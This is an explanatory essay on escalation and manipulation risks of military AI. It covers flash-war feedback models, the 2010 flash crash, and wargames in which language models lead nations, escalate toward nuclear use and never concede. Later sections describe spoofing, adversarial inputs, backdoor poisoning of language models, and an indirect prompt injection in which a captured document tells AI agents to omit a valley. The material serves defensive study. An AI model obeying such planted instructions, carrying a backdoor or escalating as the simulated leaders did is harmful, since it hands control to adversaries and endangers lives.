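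A real escalation loop between two pricing programs drove the price of a textbook on fly genetics above $23.6 million on Amazon in April 2011. According to Defense One, one bookseller's program set its price at 1.27059 times its competitor's, and the competitor's program set its price at 0.9983 times the first seller's. Each round of updates raised the prices by about 27 per cent. At that rate, a $100 book would reach $23.6 million in about 52 rounds. The programs updated their prices roughly once a day, so the sellers had weeks to notice. The loop continued because nobody was watching and neither program had a maximum price.

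In the model, a maximum on one side's response limits both sides, because B's response is always a multiple of A's. The exchange still continues at the higher level until someone stops it or one side runs out of weapons.

A pause gives people a chance to change the multipliers. Suppose both systems stop after four round trips, when A's action has reached 2.1, and wait ten minutes for their commanders. If the commanders change nothing, the growth resumes where it left off. If B's commander lowers B's multiplier from 1.1 to 0.8, *ab* falls to 0.88, and A's action drops below its original size after six more round trips. In this model, B could also end the exchange by not responding, since A only ever answers B, but a real opponent might go on attacking.

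Fixed multipliers are the model's least realistic feature. Weapons are more likely to have thresholds, like the limit in Defense One's example. If both sides answer any action smaller than 3 with 0.8 times its size, and anything larger with 1.2 times its size, an incident of size 2 dies out but one of size 4 grows without limit. Engineers who tested only small incidents would conclude that the systems were stable.

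The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson studied a similar problem in the 1930s, using equations for the armaments *x* and *y* of two rival countries:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, *α* and *β* measure how strongly the cost of its own arms restrains it, and *g* and *h* measure its standing grievances. When *x* stops changing, it equals (*k*/*α*)*y* plus a constant, so *k*/*α* corresponds to *a* in the simple model, and *l*/*β* corresponds to *b*. Richardson's arms race settles down if *kl* is less than *αβ*, which is the same condition as *ab* being less than 1.

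His grievance terms add to the simple model a constant amount of hostility that does not depend on what the other side does. If each side responds with 0.8 times the other's last action plus one unit of hostile action, the exchange settles at five units each instead of falling to zero.

Richardson's equations described military budgets over several years, so any success they had is not evidence that they also describe exchanges lasting minutes. He said they showed "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Automated systems fit that description better than governments do, unless their designers program them to stop under certain conditions.

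### The flash crash of 2010

Advocates of the flash-war argument rely heavily on the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated it together and released their findings on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010).

At 2.32 p.m. on 6 May, when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. The program sold at a target rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them again, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than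 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

All this reselling counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In the feedback model, each contract it sold had to set off more than eleven trades for this effect alone to increase the next minute's sales, because 9 per cent of eleven is just under one. Ordinary trading was unlikely to do that, but a burst of reselling between fast traders might. The program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

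The final drop came at 2.45 p.m. A letter on the SEC's website from CME Group, the exchange's owner, describes a fall of 12.75 points in about half a second, the last six points in five thousandths of a second. The fall triggered an automatic five-second pause in trading. When trading resumed, E-mini prices steadied and began to recover.

Individual shares fared worse. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop after sudden price changes. A pause that applied to everyone had helped, but these systems stopped separately, which took away the buyers and made matters worse. Some shares briefly sold for a cent. At its lowest point the Dow Jones index was down 998.5 points, or about 9 per cent, but it regained most of the loss that afternoon. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

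The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law names high-frequency trading as the main driver of the crash. The regulators gave more weight to the fund's sale and said the fast traders spread and amplified its effects. In 2015 American authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with placing large fake orders that had contributed to the fall, and in 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. How much the orders contributed is disputed, but the standard example of an accidental spiral may have been partly the result of manipulation.

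### How far the comparison goes

The crash is good evidence that programs can follow their instructions and still together produce a result that none of their owners wanted, faster than people can understand it. It happened in a regulated market where every program worked under the same published rules, whereas opposing armies have no such rules for their software.

The exchange that ran the E-mini market could stop all trading in those contracts at once, but nobody can suspend a battle for both sides. As a substitute, the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes that states agree on a measure of escalation, based on things like the number of combatants and fronts, and build a circuit breaker into every autonomous weapon to pause attacks when the measure rises too quickly. Sensors would keep working during a pause. The centre concedes that an aggressor might achieve its aims while staying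 just below the limit.

Without such a breaker, either side can still stop alone, but Defense One compares its position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. A country that stops retaliating first leaves itself open to attack. In the feedback model, however, one side could stop the escalation by replying a little less forcefully each time, which would expose it less than stopping altogether.

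A flash war would be much worse than a flash crash of the same speed, because no one can cancel a missile strike afterwards the way the exchanges cancelled trades.

Limited ammunition can stop this kind of escalation. Traders can resell the same contract thousands of times, but a missile can be fired only once. If A's first action were a single missile and each side then answered with 1.1 times the other's last action, A would have fired about 64 missiles by the end of the 13th round trip. A battery with 16 ready to fire would run out during the seventh. Cheap drones raise this limit, and it hardly applies to cyber-attacks.

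Weapons also take time to reach their targets. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs four minutes to cover ten kilometres. If two drone units that far apart each waited for the other's drones to arrive before responding, thirteen rounds of attack and response would take about an hour and three-quarters, compared with 26 seconds in the example with one-second responses. An officer would have time to telephone headquarters, provided someone had noticed that the exchange was growing. The comparison with trading therefore fits cyber-attacks and jamming best, followed by forces already within seconds of each other, such as ships or aircraft shadowing a rival's patrol.

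### Games with human players

No flash war has happened, so researchers have studied simulated crises instead. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame that the American research organisation RAND held to explore how autonomous systems might affect deterrence. Human players led countries whose future forces relied heavily on such systems, in a confrontation that set China against the United States and its allies. The speed of the systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their forces in order to show resolve, which makes an accident more likely when the other side is most alarmed.

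The game was exploratory and used no real weapons software, so the escalation depended on the researchers' assumptions about how such software would behave. Wong and colleagues recommended running further games with other scenarios and assessing how much each new system might contribute to escalation.

Later games showed no such effect. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports crisis simulations from early 2023 designed as a randomised trial. The researchers varied how much AI the rival great power appeared to have. This made no observable difference to the players' strategies, which generally combined diplomatic, economic and military measures.

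The two results are compatible. The CSIS trial tested whether people choose differently when they think their rival has advanced AI, but the players still made every choice themselves. In RAND's game, the machines could act before the players did. If both findings hold up, the danger comes much more from letting machines respond than from knowing that the enemy has AI.

### Language models as national leaders

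In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) replaced the human players with language models. Eight copies of the same model each led an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. Every day each copy chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model summarised the consequences. The researchers scored the actions for escalation, giving −2 for conciliatory steps, 4 for posturing, 28 for conventional violence and 60 for nuclear weapons. They tested five models in three scenarios, one of which began with no conflict, and ran each combination ten times.

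No model's average score fell significantly over the 14 days in any scenario. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted these jumps. Nuclear attacks made up 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions in that scenario, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training used them in about 7 per cent of its actions.

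The average escalation score can mislead because it adds up all of a country's actions. In the same scenario, GPT-4 scored 9.8 without committing any violent acts, while Llama-2 scored 4.4 despite using violence and occasionally nuclear weapons. A government would presumably prefer GPT-4 as an adviser, but GPT-4 scored higher because it took about three times as many actions.

These models are long obsolete and their percentages are now of historical interest, but the experiment's design is still useful and others have reused it. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the scenario without an initial conflict to see whether users could reduce the escalation by simple means. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain.

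One change lowered the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. The other added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words.

| Treatment | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | −28% |
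| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

The model had rarely used nuclear weapons before, and with the de-escalation instruction it stopped using them. A short summary of research on escalation had much less effect, lowering the average by 8 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

Their results show that escalation in these games was not a fixed property of the model. But escalation scores tended to rise over the 14 days under every treatment, and the experiment covered one model, with ten runs for each treatment. It also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. All eight countries received the same instruction, whereas in a real crisis a government can choose the instructions only for its own software.

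*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some evidence about what happens when only one side is restrained. Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, not their values on Payne's scale, which had a maximum of 1,000.

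In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and kept to it. It lost all four of these games to other models, which adapted to its restraint and escalated safely. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, and the median of its highest action per game rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900 (beyond an explicit threat of strategic nuclear attack). In the feedback model, a restrained side can stop the growth but loses every exchange. GPT-5.2's defeats show that restraint can also lose the whole game when the opponent exploits it.

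The deadline games are also relevant to the premise about testing, because a long record of an opponent's behaviour did not help Claude once the conditions changed. Claude predicted its opponents well in the open-ended games, with an average error of 85 points. In one deadline game, however, it was close to victory and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve, just before GPT-5.2 escalated and won. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference.

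Claude used tactical or strategic nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its appearances in these games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The most conciliatory move they made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of all actions.

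Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Occasionally the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected model knew that this was unintended. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents affecting GPT-5.2's actions caused the other two. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had ordered nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the program turned them into a full strategic attack. An accident of the same size would have mattered far less at the start of the game, but GPT-5.2 had already escalated so far that one random step led to all-out war.

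### From simulated leaders to fielded weapons

Payne's percentages can't be used to predict how two uncrewed patrol boats will behave when they meet, because the boats' software, unlike a model playing a president, doesn't assess its opponent's resolve. RAND has also run games about the machines themselves. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles in battles between companies of soldiers. Such a game can be used to study who wins a fight, but it begins after the decision to fight. In *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, Heath (2023) warns against using combat games to study political questions such as how to control escalation, because political and combat questions require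 different information.

The language-model experiments are more relevant to software that advises commanders. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, distinguish automated self-defence, where a machine's response could itself start a conflict, from decision-support systems, where people still make the final choice. Staff who ask a model for options in a crisis are using it for decision support. If the model never offers a concession, as in Payne's games, they may not consider one.

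The simulations also provide little evidence about speed, which is central to the flash-war argument. Turns in Payne's games represented stages of a crisis, and each model had as long as it needed to write out its reasoning. In terms of the feedback model, the experiments are evidence about the size of the multipliers when language models make the decisions. This evidence is indirect because the researchers chose the scales, so a rise from 450 to 900 does not mean that the violence doubled.

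Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China. But human players escalate too. In games about a conflict that threatened to become a regional war, described in CSIS's *The Coming Storm*, most participants felt a pull to escalate even though they expected to gain little by it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls for experiments that calibrate both the AI players and the games, so that researchers can tell how much each contributes to an outcome.

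### The sceptics' case

Sceptics point out that there is no known case of a flash war, although navies have had automatic close-range defences since about 1980. Machines have also given false warnings of nuclear attack without starting a war. On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet warning system reported, at its highest confidence level, that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, doubted that a real attack would involve so few missiles and did not pass on the alarm.

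This is more reassuring the more opportunities there have been for a flash war. Automatic ship defences shoot at missiles, not at the enemy's territory, so decades of using them provide little evidence about automated counter-attack. If there had been 20 confrontations in which both sides had automated responses that could feed a spiral, and none had spiralled, the risk per confrontation could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. There may well have been fewer than 20. Petrov's case is also a single decision by an officer who already distrusted the system, and another officer might have followed the rules and reported the attack.

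A better argument for the sceptics is that leaders keep control of the decision to escalate and often choose not to. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In the feedback model, his decision corresponds to a multiplier close to zero. If more fighting takes place between uncrewed machines, leaders may find such restraint easier because there will be no crew deaths to avenge.

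Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine why the Cold War's many proxy conflicts never became a direct war between the great powers. They credit communication between the two sides, each side's knowledge of the other's nuclear red lines, enough distance between patrons and their clients for a patron to hold back, and the hours leaders had to make decisions. They argue that the risk was high throughout and that people managed it, sometimes only narrowly. They think AI could weaken several of these safeguards, above all by shortening the time for decisions, though it might also help governments manage crises.

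The sceptics' argument is strongest as an objection to the word "war". Two groups of automated weapons could plausibly fight each other until they ran out of ammunition or targets, and still leave governments hours to decide what to do next. But leaders would face a different decision than before the fight. If a half-minute exchange sank a ship with 200 sailors on board, a president who would have ignored the loss of a drone might feel obliged to retaliate.

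## Manipulation by cyber-attack and deception

Someone could deliberately start a flash war by making one side's systems register an attack that never happened. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper by Vignard for UNIDIR, raises the possibility of a cyber operation designed to set off this kind of escalation. Most attackers would have a smaller aim, such as making one drone miss. They can interfere at any step between sensor and action, and the drone's behaviour depends on whether they have removed information, falsified it or started giving the orders themselves.

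### Jamming, deception and takeover

Jamming masks a signal with noise, so the system loses information. In deception, the system processes false information as real and acts on it, and in a takeover, someone other than its owner controls it. Suppose a drone is flying north to attack a bridge, using satellite navigation and a radio link to its crew.

| Attack | What reaches the drone | What the drone does | What its crew sees |
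|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Noise | Follows the designers' rule for a lost signal: circle, land, fly home or carry on | The position or the video drops out |
| Deception | A false position, 2 km east of the real one | Steers west to correct the supposed error and strikes 2 km west of the bridge | A normal flight on the map |
| Takeover | An order to land, in the correct format | Lands where the enemy wants it | Controls that no longer respond |

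Anyone who knows how a drone is programmed to respond to a lost signal can predict what it will do when jammed. If it is programmed to return home, an enemy can jam it and follow it back to its crew. The Department of Defense's Directive limits the danger for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms by requiring that they not select new targets when they lose their link.

Jamming the link between a weapon and its operator has little effect if the weapon can work without it, which is one reason armed forces want autonomy. But an autonomous weapon still relies on its sensors, and it has no operator who might notice that their data are wrong. Autonomy that protects a weapon from jamming can therefore make it more vulnerable to deception.

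An attacker can also combine cyber-attack with deception. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant around 2010, took over the machines' controls and replayed normal readings to the operators, so they did not know anything was wrong.

### False navigation signals

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive from at least four satellites. A timing error of a millionth of a second changes the measured distance to a satellite by 300 metres. The signals are extremely weak after travelling 20,000 kilometres, and the ordinary civilian GPS signal has a published format and carries no proof of who sent it. A nearby transmitter can therefore send stronger imitations with altered timing. A receiver that locks on to them will calculate a false position without reporting a fault.

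In 2012 Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas tested GPS spoofing on a small helicopter drone in New Mexico. From about 600 metres away, they sent false signals indicating that the hovering drone was climbing. The autopilot responded by making it descend, and a safety pilot had to stop it before it hit the ground. The drone used civilian GPS, and the team knew exactly where it was.

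Spoofing has since become routine in Ukraine, whose Pokrova system feeds false positions to incoming Russian drones and missiles. Russia launched 188 drones on the night of 25 November 2024. The Ukrainian air force reported that it had shot down 76 and lost track of about 95, probably because of electronic warfare, and that five had flown towards Belarus. These figures come only from Ukraine and do not separate spoofed drones from jammed ones.

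Russian electronic warfare has had large effects. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that the GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shell hit its target about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, and 6 per cent six weeks later. These figures don't show how many shells missed because they lost GPS and how many because they followed a false signal.

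The most famous alleged case is disputed. In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost intact American RQ-170 stealth drone. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had jammed the drone's control link, leaving it on autopilot, and then spoofed its GPS so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction. The drone probably had encrypted GPS and a second navigation system that used no outside signals, and spoofing an aircraft into a survivable landing takes far more precision than sending it off course. The Texas test makes part of the Iranian story plausible, but neither government has published evidence that would settle the matter.

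### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an object or signal that someone has altered to make a trained model misread it. Snow on a tractor can also cause a misreading, but an attacker can search for the change that works best. Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues explained in 2014 why that change can be very small.

Suppose a classifier takes an image of 10,000 pixels as input, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, adds a constant and turns the total into a probability with the same formula as in the muddy-tank example. An image of a truck produces a total of −3, so the classifier gives it a 5 per cent probability of being a tank. An attacker who knows the weights makes every pixel with a positive weight brighter by 0.05 and every other pixel darker by 0.05. Each change raises the total by only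 0.0005, but together the 10,000 changes raise it by 5, to 2, and the probability of "tank" rises to 88 per cent. A person would see almost the same picture. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.05.

On a real object, the pattern also has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. Their classifier read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit in every laboratory photograph and in 85 per cent of video frames from a moving car. Anish Athalye and colleagues printed a plastic turtle that a network labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Each team had full access to the network it attacked.

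In 2025 Ningfei Wang and colleagues tried published attacks of this kind on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. Some worked every time on a particular system, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research suggested. One likely reason is that many cars store a sign after detecting it once, so an attack has to work throughout the approach. Tracking an object over many frames might protect a drone in a similar way.

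People can also deceive a classifier without knowing its weights. Paul Scharre describes in a 2023 book how engineers spent several days training a robot to detect approaching Marines, then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. All eight succeeded, and they needed only to guess that the robot had learned what walking people look like. This is an anecdote about one early system.

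### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning corrupts a model's training data so that the model behaves wrongly. One form installs a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. A poisoned tank classifier might pass every test but label any vehicle with a certain painted mark as a truck.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger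 while writing normally otherwise.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The largest model in the study was trained on 260 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of them would take about 155,000 documents of the length the team used, whereas 250 such documents make up 0.00016 per cent.

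The team also trained an existing model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Phrases similar to the trigger rarely set off the behaviour, and the model's scores on standard tests hardly changed. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would therefore be unlikely to find such a backdoor by trying ordinary requests.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that developers do before releasing a model, so they did not show a complete attack on a finished product. In one experiment, extra training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. A backdoor that makes an agent plan a bad strike might also need many more documents than one that makes a model produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour.

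The number 250 can't be applied to image classifiers in weapons, which learn from different data in a different way. Anyone can publish a web page that a language model may later learn from, but an army's images of tanks come largely from its own cameras. An enemy still has two opportunities to influence what a classifier learns. Armed forces often start from a model that someone else trained on public data. They also retrain their classifiers on images from the battlefield, where the enemy decides how to paint its vehicles and where to leave decoys.

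### Compromised suppliers and updates

An attacker who breaks into a supplier can alter a weapon's software before delivery or through a later update. No publicly known case involves an AI weapon, but attackers have done this to other software. In 2020 intruders, whom the American government identified as Russian intelligence, hid code in an update to network-management software from the company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The update carried the company's genuine digital signature because the intruders had altered it before the company signed it.

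On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, attackers entered the management network of a satellite internet service run by the American company Viasat. They sent commands that overwrote part of the memory in tens of thousands of modems. Ukrainian users, including the armed forces, lost their connection, as they would have if the signal had been jammed. But the modems had executed the attackers' commands, and many needed replacing.

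Vignard points out that a flaw shared by a whole class of weapons may go unnoticed for longer if they are autonomous, because their operators have less contact with them. An attacker can also choose when to exploit the flaw. In the earlier fleet example, a shared error disabled all 100 drones on one sortie in a hundred, at random. An enemy who discovered that error could wait to exploit it until the most important sortie of the war, so a peacetime failure rate of 1 per cent would not predict the risk of failure on that sortie.

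### Misleading text

A language-model agent receives both its orders and the material it works on as text. If a web page or a captured document contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

A staff agent might read captured documents and suggest where to send reconnaissance drones. If one document falsely states that a valley is empty and the agent accepts this, it has been deceived as a human analyst might be. Another document might contain an instruction for AI systems to omit the valley from their reports. If the agent complies, the enemy has taken control of part of its work by leaving a document where the other side would find it.

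Similar attacks have worked on office software. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security revealed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. That October, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. They defeated most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The researchers succeeded more often because they adapted their attacks to each defence, as a real enemy would. Newer models may be less vulnerable.

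### Captured command links

To take over a drone through its radio link, an attacker has to send orders that the drone accepts as coming from its controller. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the messages. Authentication, usually a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key, lets the drone reject orders from anyone without the key.

A drone's radio link may lack encryption, authentication or both. In 2009 American forces found that insurgents in Iraq had recorded live video from Predator drones with software that cost about $26, because the drones sent the video unencrypted. The insurgents could watch the video but could not steer the drones. Some hobby drones have weaker control links, and companies sell police forces equipment that takes control of certain models and lands them. An enemy who captures a ground station with its keys still loaded needs much less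 technical skill to exploit the link, at least until the owner changes the keys.

### Security audits of weapons

The best-known public audit of weapon security is GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), which examined results from tests that ran from 2012 to 2017 and concluded that nearly all the newest weapons had vulnerabilities. It blamed this partly on the Pentagon's late start in making security a priority. Newser lists easy-to-guess passwords and known but unfixed flaws among the problems. In one case, quoted in Federal Times' *Are Pentagon weapons systems vulnerable to cyberattacks?*, two testers got into a weapon system in one hour and had full control of it within a day. In another test, the team forced a system to restart, and its operators did not suspect an attack because they were used to unexplained crashes.

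Lygaas, a journalist, noted that one of the tested weapons kept out remote intruders, though not people who already had inside access. GAO thought the tests were too limited to have found more than a fraction of the flaws. The auditors did not name the weapons, for secrecy, so outsiders can't check which have improved since.

In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) judged whether 12 systems could survive the threats they would face. Six could, two partly could and four could not, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems, or 30 per cent, had passed. The rise to half may be chance. If the true rate were still 30 per cent, six or more systems would pass in about one of every eight groups of 12. Survivability also covers physical attack, so these figures do not measure computer security alone.

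Some systems may look safer than they are because testers could not attack every part of them. DOT&E reports that some networks and sub-systems were off-limits to cyber testing during the year. It also recommends examining suppliers and the facilities where contractors build software.

Late testing is another problem. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the programme to give the B-52 bomber new engines plans to hold two important cybersecurity tests after production starts. Pentagon guidance at the time recommended holding them during development, when flaws are easier to fix.

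### AI systems as attackers

The GAO findings came from human testers, but AI models can now do some of this work. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke through in every completed run without human help, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

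The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The network also contained no weapon. A missile's guidance computer may run specialised software and be unreachable from the internet. The test is more relevant to the networks around a weapon, such as those where contractors write its code or staff prepare its maps, though it did not measure how well those networks are defended.

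Results on real products are more mixed. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges involving real software and hardware, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the top category.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and did not mention weapons. They said that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected, and that the public faces no immediate threat. In a notice on 2 December, the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". But in a statement issued with two other agencies the same day, it found no immediate and widespread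 threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

Weapons depend on cryptography to recognise their controllers' orders and their suppliers' updates. If an enemy could forge a supplier's signature, a drone might install hostile software as a genuine update. The announcement does not show that the weaknesses allow such forgery, or that any weapon uses the affected methods. If some do, replacing the cryptography could take a long time, since even the two companies do not expect to finish changing their own systems until the first half of 2027.

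### How much an attacker has to know

Alice Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network, a think tank, argues that AI systems create new vulnerabilities and that attacking such a system often takes less expertise than building it. That is probably true, but it leaves out the access an attacker needs. Many published attacks assume that the attacker can read the model's weights, submit thousands of trial images or add documents to the training data, and an enemy may be unable to do any of these.

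In the 10,000-pixel example, an attacker who knows every weight raises the total by 5. An attacker who has only a similar model, and guesses the right direction for 60 per cent of the pixels, raises it by 1, because the 4,000 wrong guesses cancel out 4,000 of the 6,000 right ones. The probability of "tank" then rises from 5 to 12 per cent, which is unlikely to change the label. If 80 per cent of the guesses are right, the probability reaches 50 per cent.

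A drone that crashes behind enemy lines may contain a working copy of its classifier, and enemy engineers can then test at leisure which patterns fool it. The owner can respond by changing the model, but has to do so on every drone that carries it. The new model may also make some of the same mistakes, particularly if both models were trained on the same images.

AI models that find software flaws reduce an attacker's need for expertise more than the need for access. Public evidence includes many demonstrations in laboratories and on civilian products, and many cases of spoofing in war. There is no confirmed public case of an adversarial pattern or poisoned data causing a fielded weapon to attack the wrong target. Armed forces would have good reason to keep such a case secret, so the absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none has occurred.

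### Defences and their costs

A drone can check satellite navigation against an inertial unit, which measures its own acceleration and turning and so needs no outside signal, but the unit's errors build up over time. Suppose a cheap unit can be wrong by up to 20 metres per minute of flight, and the software rejects satellite positions that differ from the unit's estimate by more than that. A false signal that drifts by 19 metres a minute will pass the check and put the drone 190 metres off course after ten minutes. A unit accurate to 1 metre a minute would keep the error below 10 metres over the same period, but it may cost more than the rest of the drone.

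Encrypted military GPS signals are much harder to imitate, although an attacker can record genuine ones and rebroadcast them with a delay. Each receiver also needs secret keys, which armed forces may not want to put in thousands of cheap drones that could fall into enemy hands. A camera that compares the ground with stored images needs no radio signals but works badly over water or fresh snow.

Engineers can make a classifier more resistant by training it on adversarial inputs. Saltini warns that this robustness often reduces performance, and a 2018 experiment by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues supports this. Their normally trained network correctly labelled 95 per cent of unaltered pictures but only about 4 per cent of pictures altered to fool it. After adversarial training, the figures were 87 and 46 per cent. Later methods have done better on both kinds of picture, but a commander may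 still have to accept more mistakes in ordinary use to protect against an attack that might never happen.

The most dependable way to protect language-model agents is to limit what they can do. An agent that reads captured documents can be built without a tool for tasking drones, and a second program can limit the agent's output to fixed kinds of facts, such as a place and a number of vehicles. Limiting the output keeps out hidden instructions but not false facts, and it discards most of the detail that made the agent useful.

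A digital signature protects an update on its way to the weapon, but it doesn't help if attackers have already compromised the supplier, as they did with SolarWinds. Buyers can have a second team inspect the code and rebuild it independently. These checks delay urgent repairs, and they would not reveal a backdoor in a neural network, because its weights contain no readable rules.

### The recall link

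A radio link lets a commander call back a weapon after launch, but it also gives an enemy a way to take control of the weapon. Suppose that on 2 of every 100 sorties, the commander learns after launch that the target is wrong. Without a link, both strikes go ahead. Suppose also that a link would let an enemy hijack one drone in every 1,000 sorties and turn it against the side that launched it, which does five times as much harm as a mistaken strike. Hijacking then adds harm equal to half a mistaken strike per 100 sorties. To be worthwhile, the link must stop at least a quarter of the mistaken strikes, and heavy jamming could make it less reliable than that.

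The comparison of averages leaves out the risk that many drones are hijacked at once. If all the drones share a key, an enemy who steals it might take over every one in the air. Giving each drone its own key limits the loss from a stolen key to one drone, but makes it harder for a neighbouring unit to take control of a drone when its crew is killed.

Designers can also restrict the link so that it carries only an order to stop. An enemy who hijacks it can then cancel attacks but can't choose new targets. Designers still have to decide what the drone does when it receives no signal. Anyone with a jammer can stop a drone that attacks only while it keeps receiving permission, or prevent the recall of one that attacks unless it is ordered to stop.

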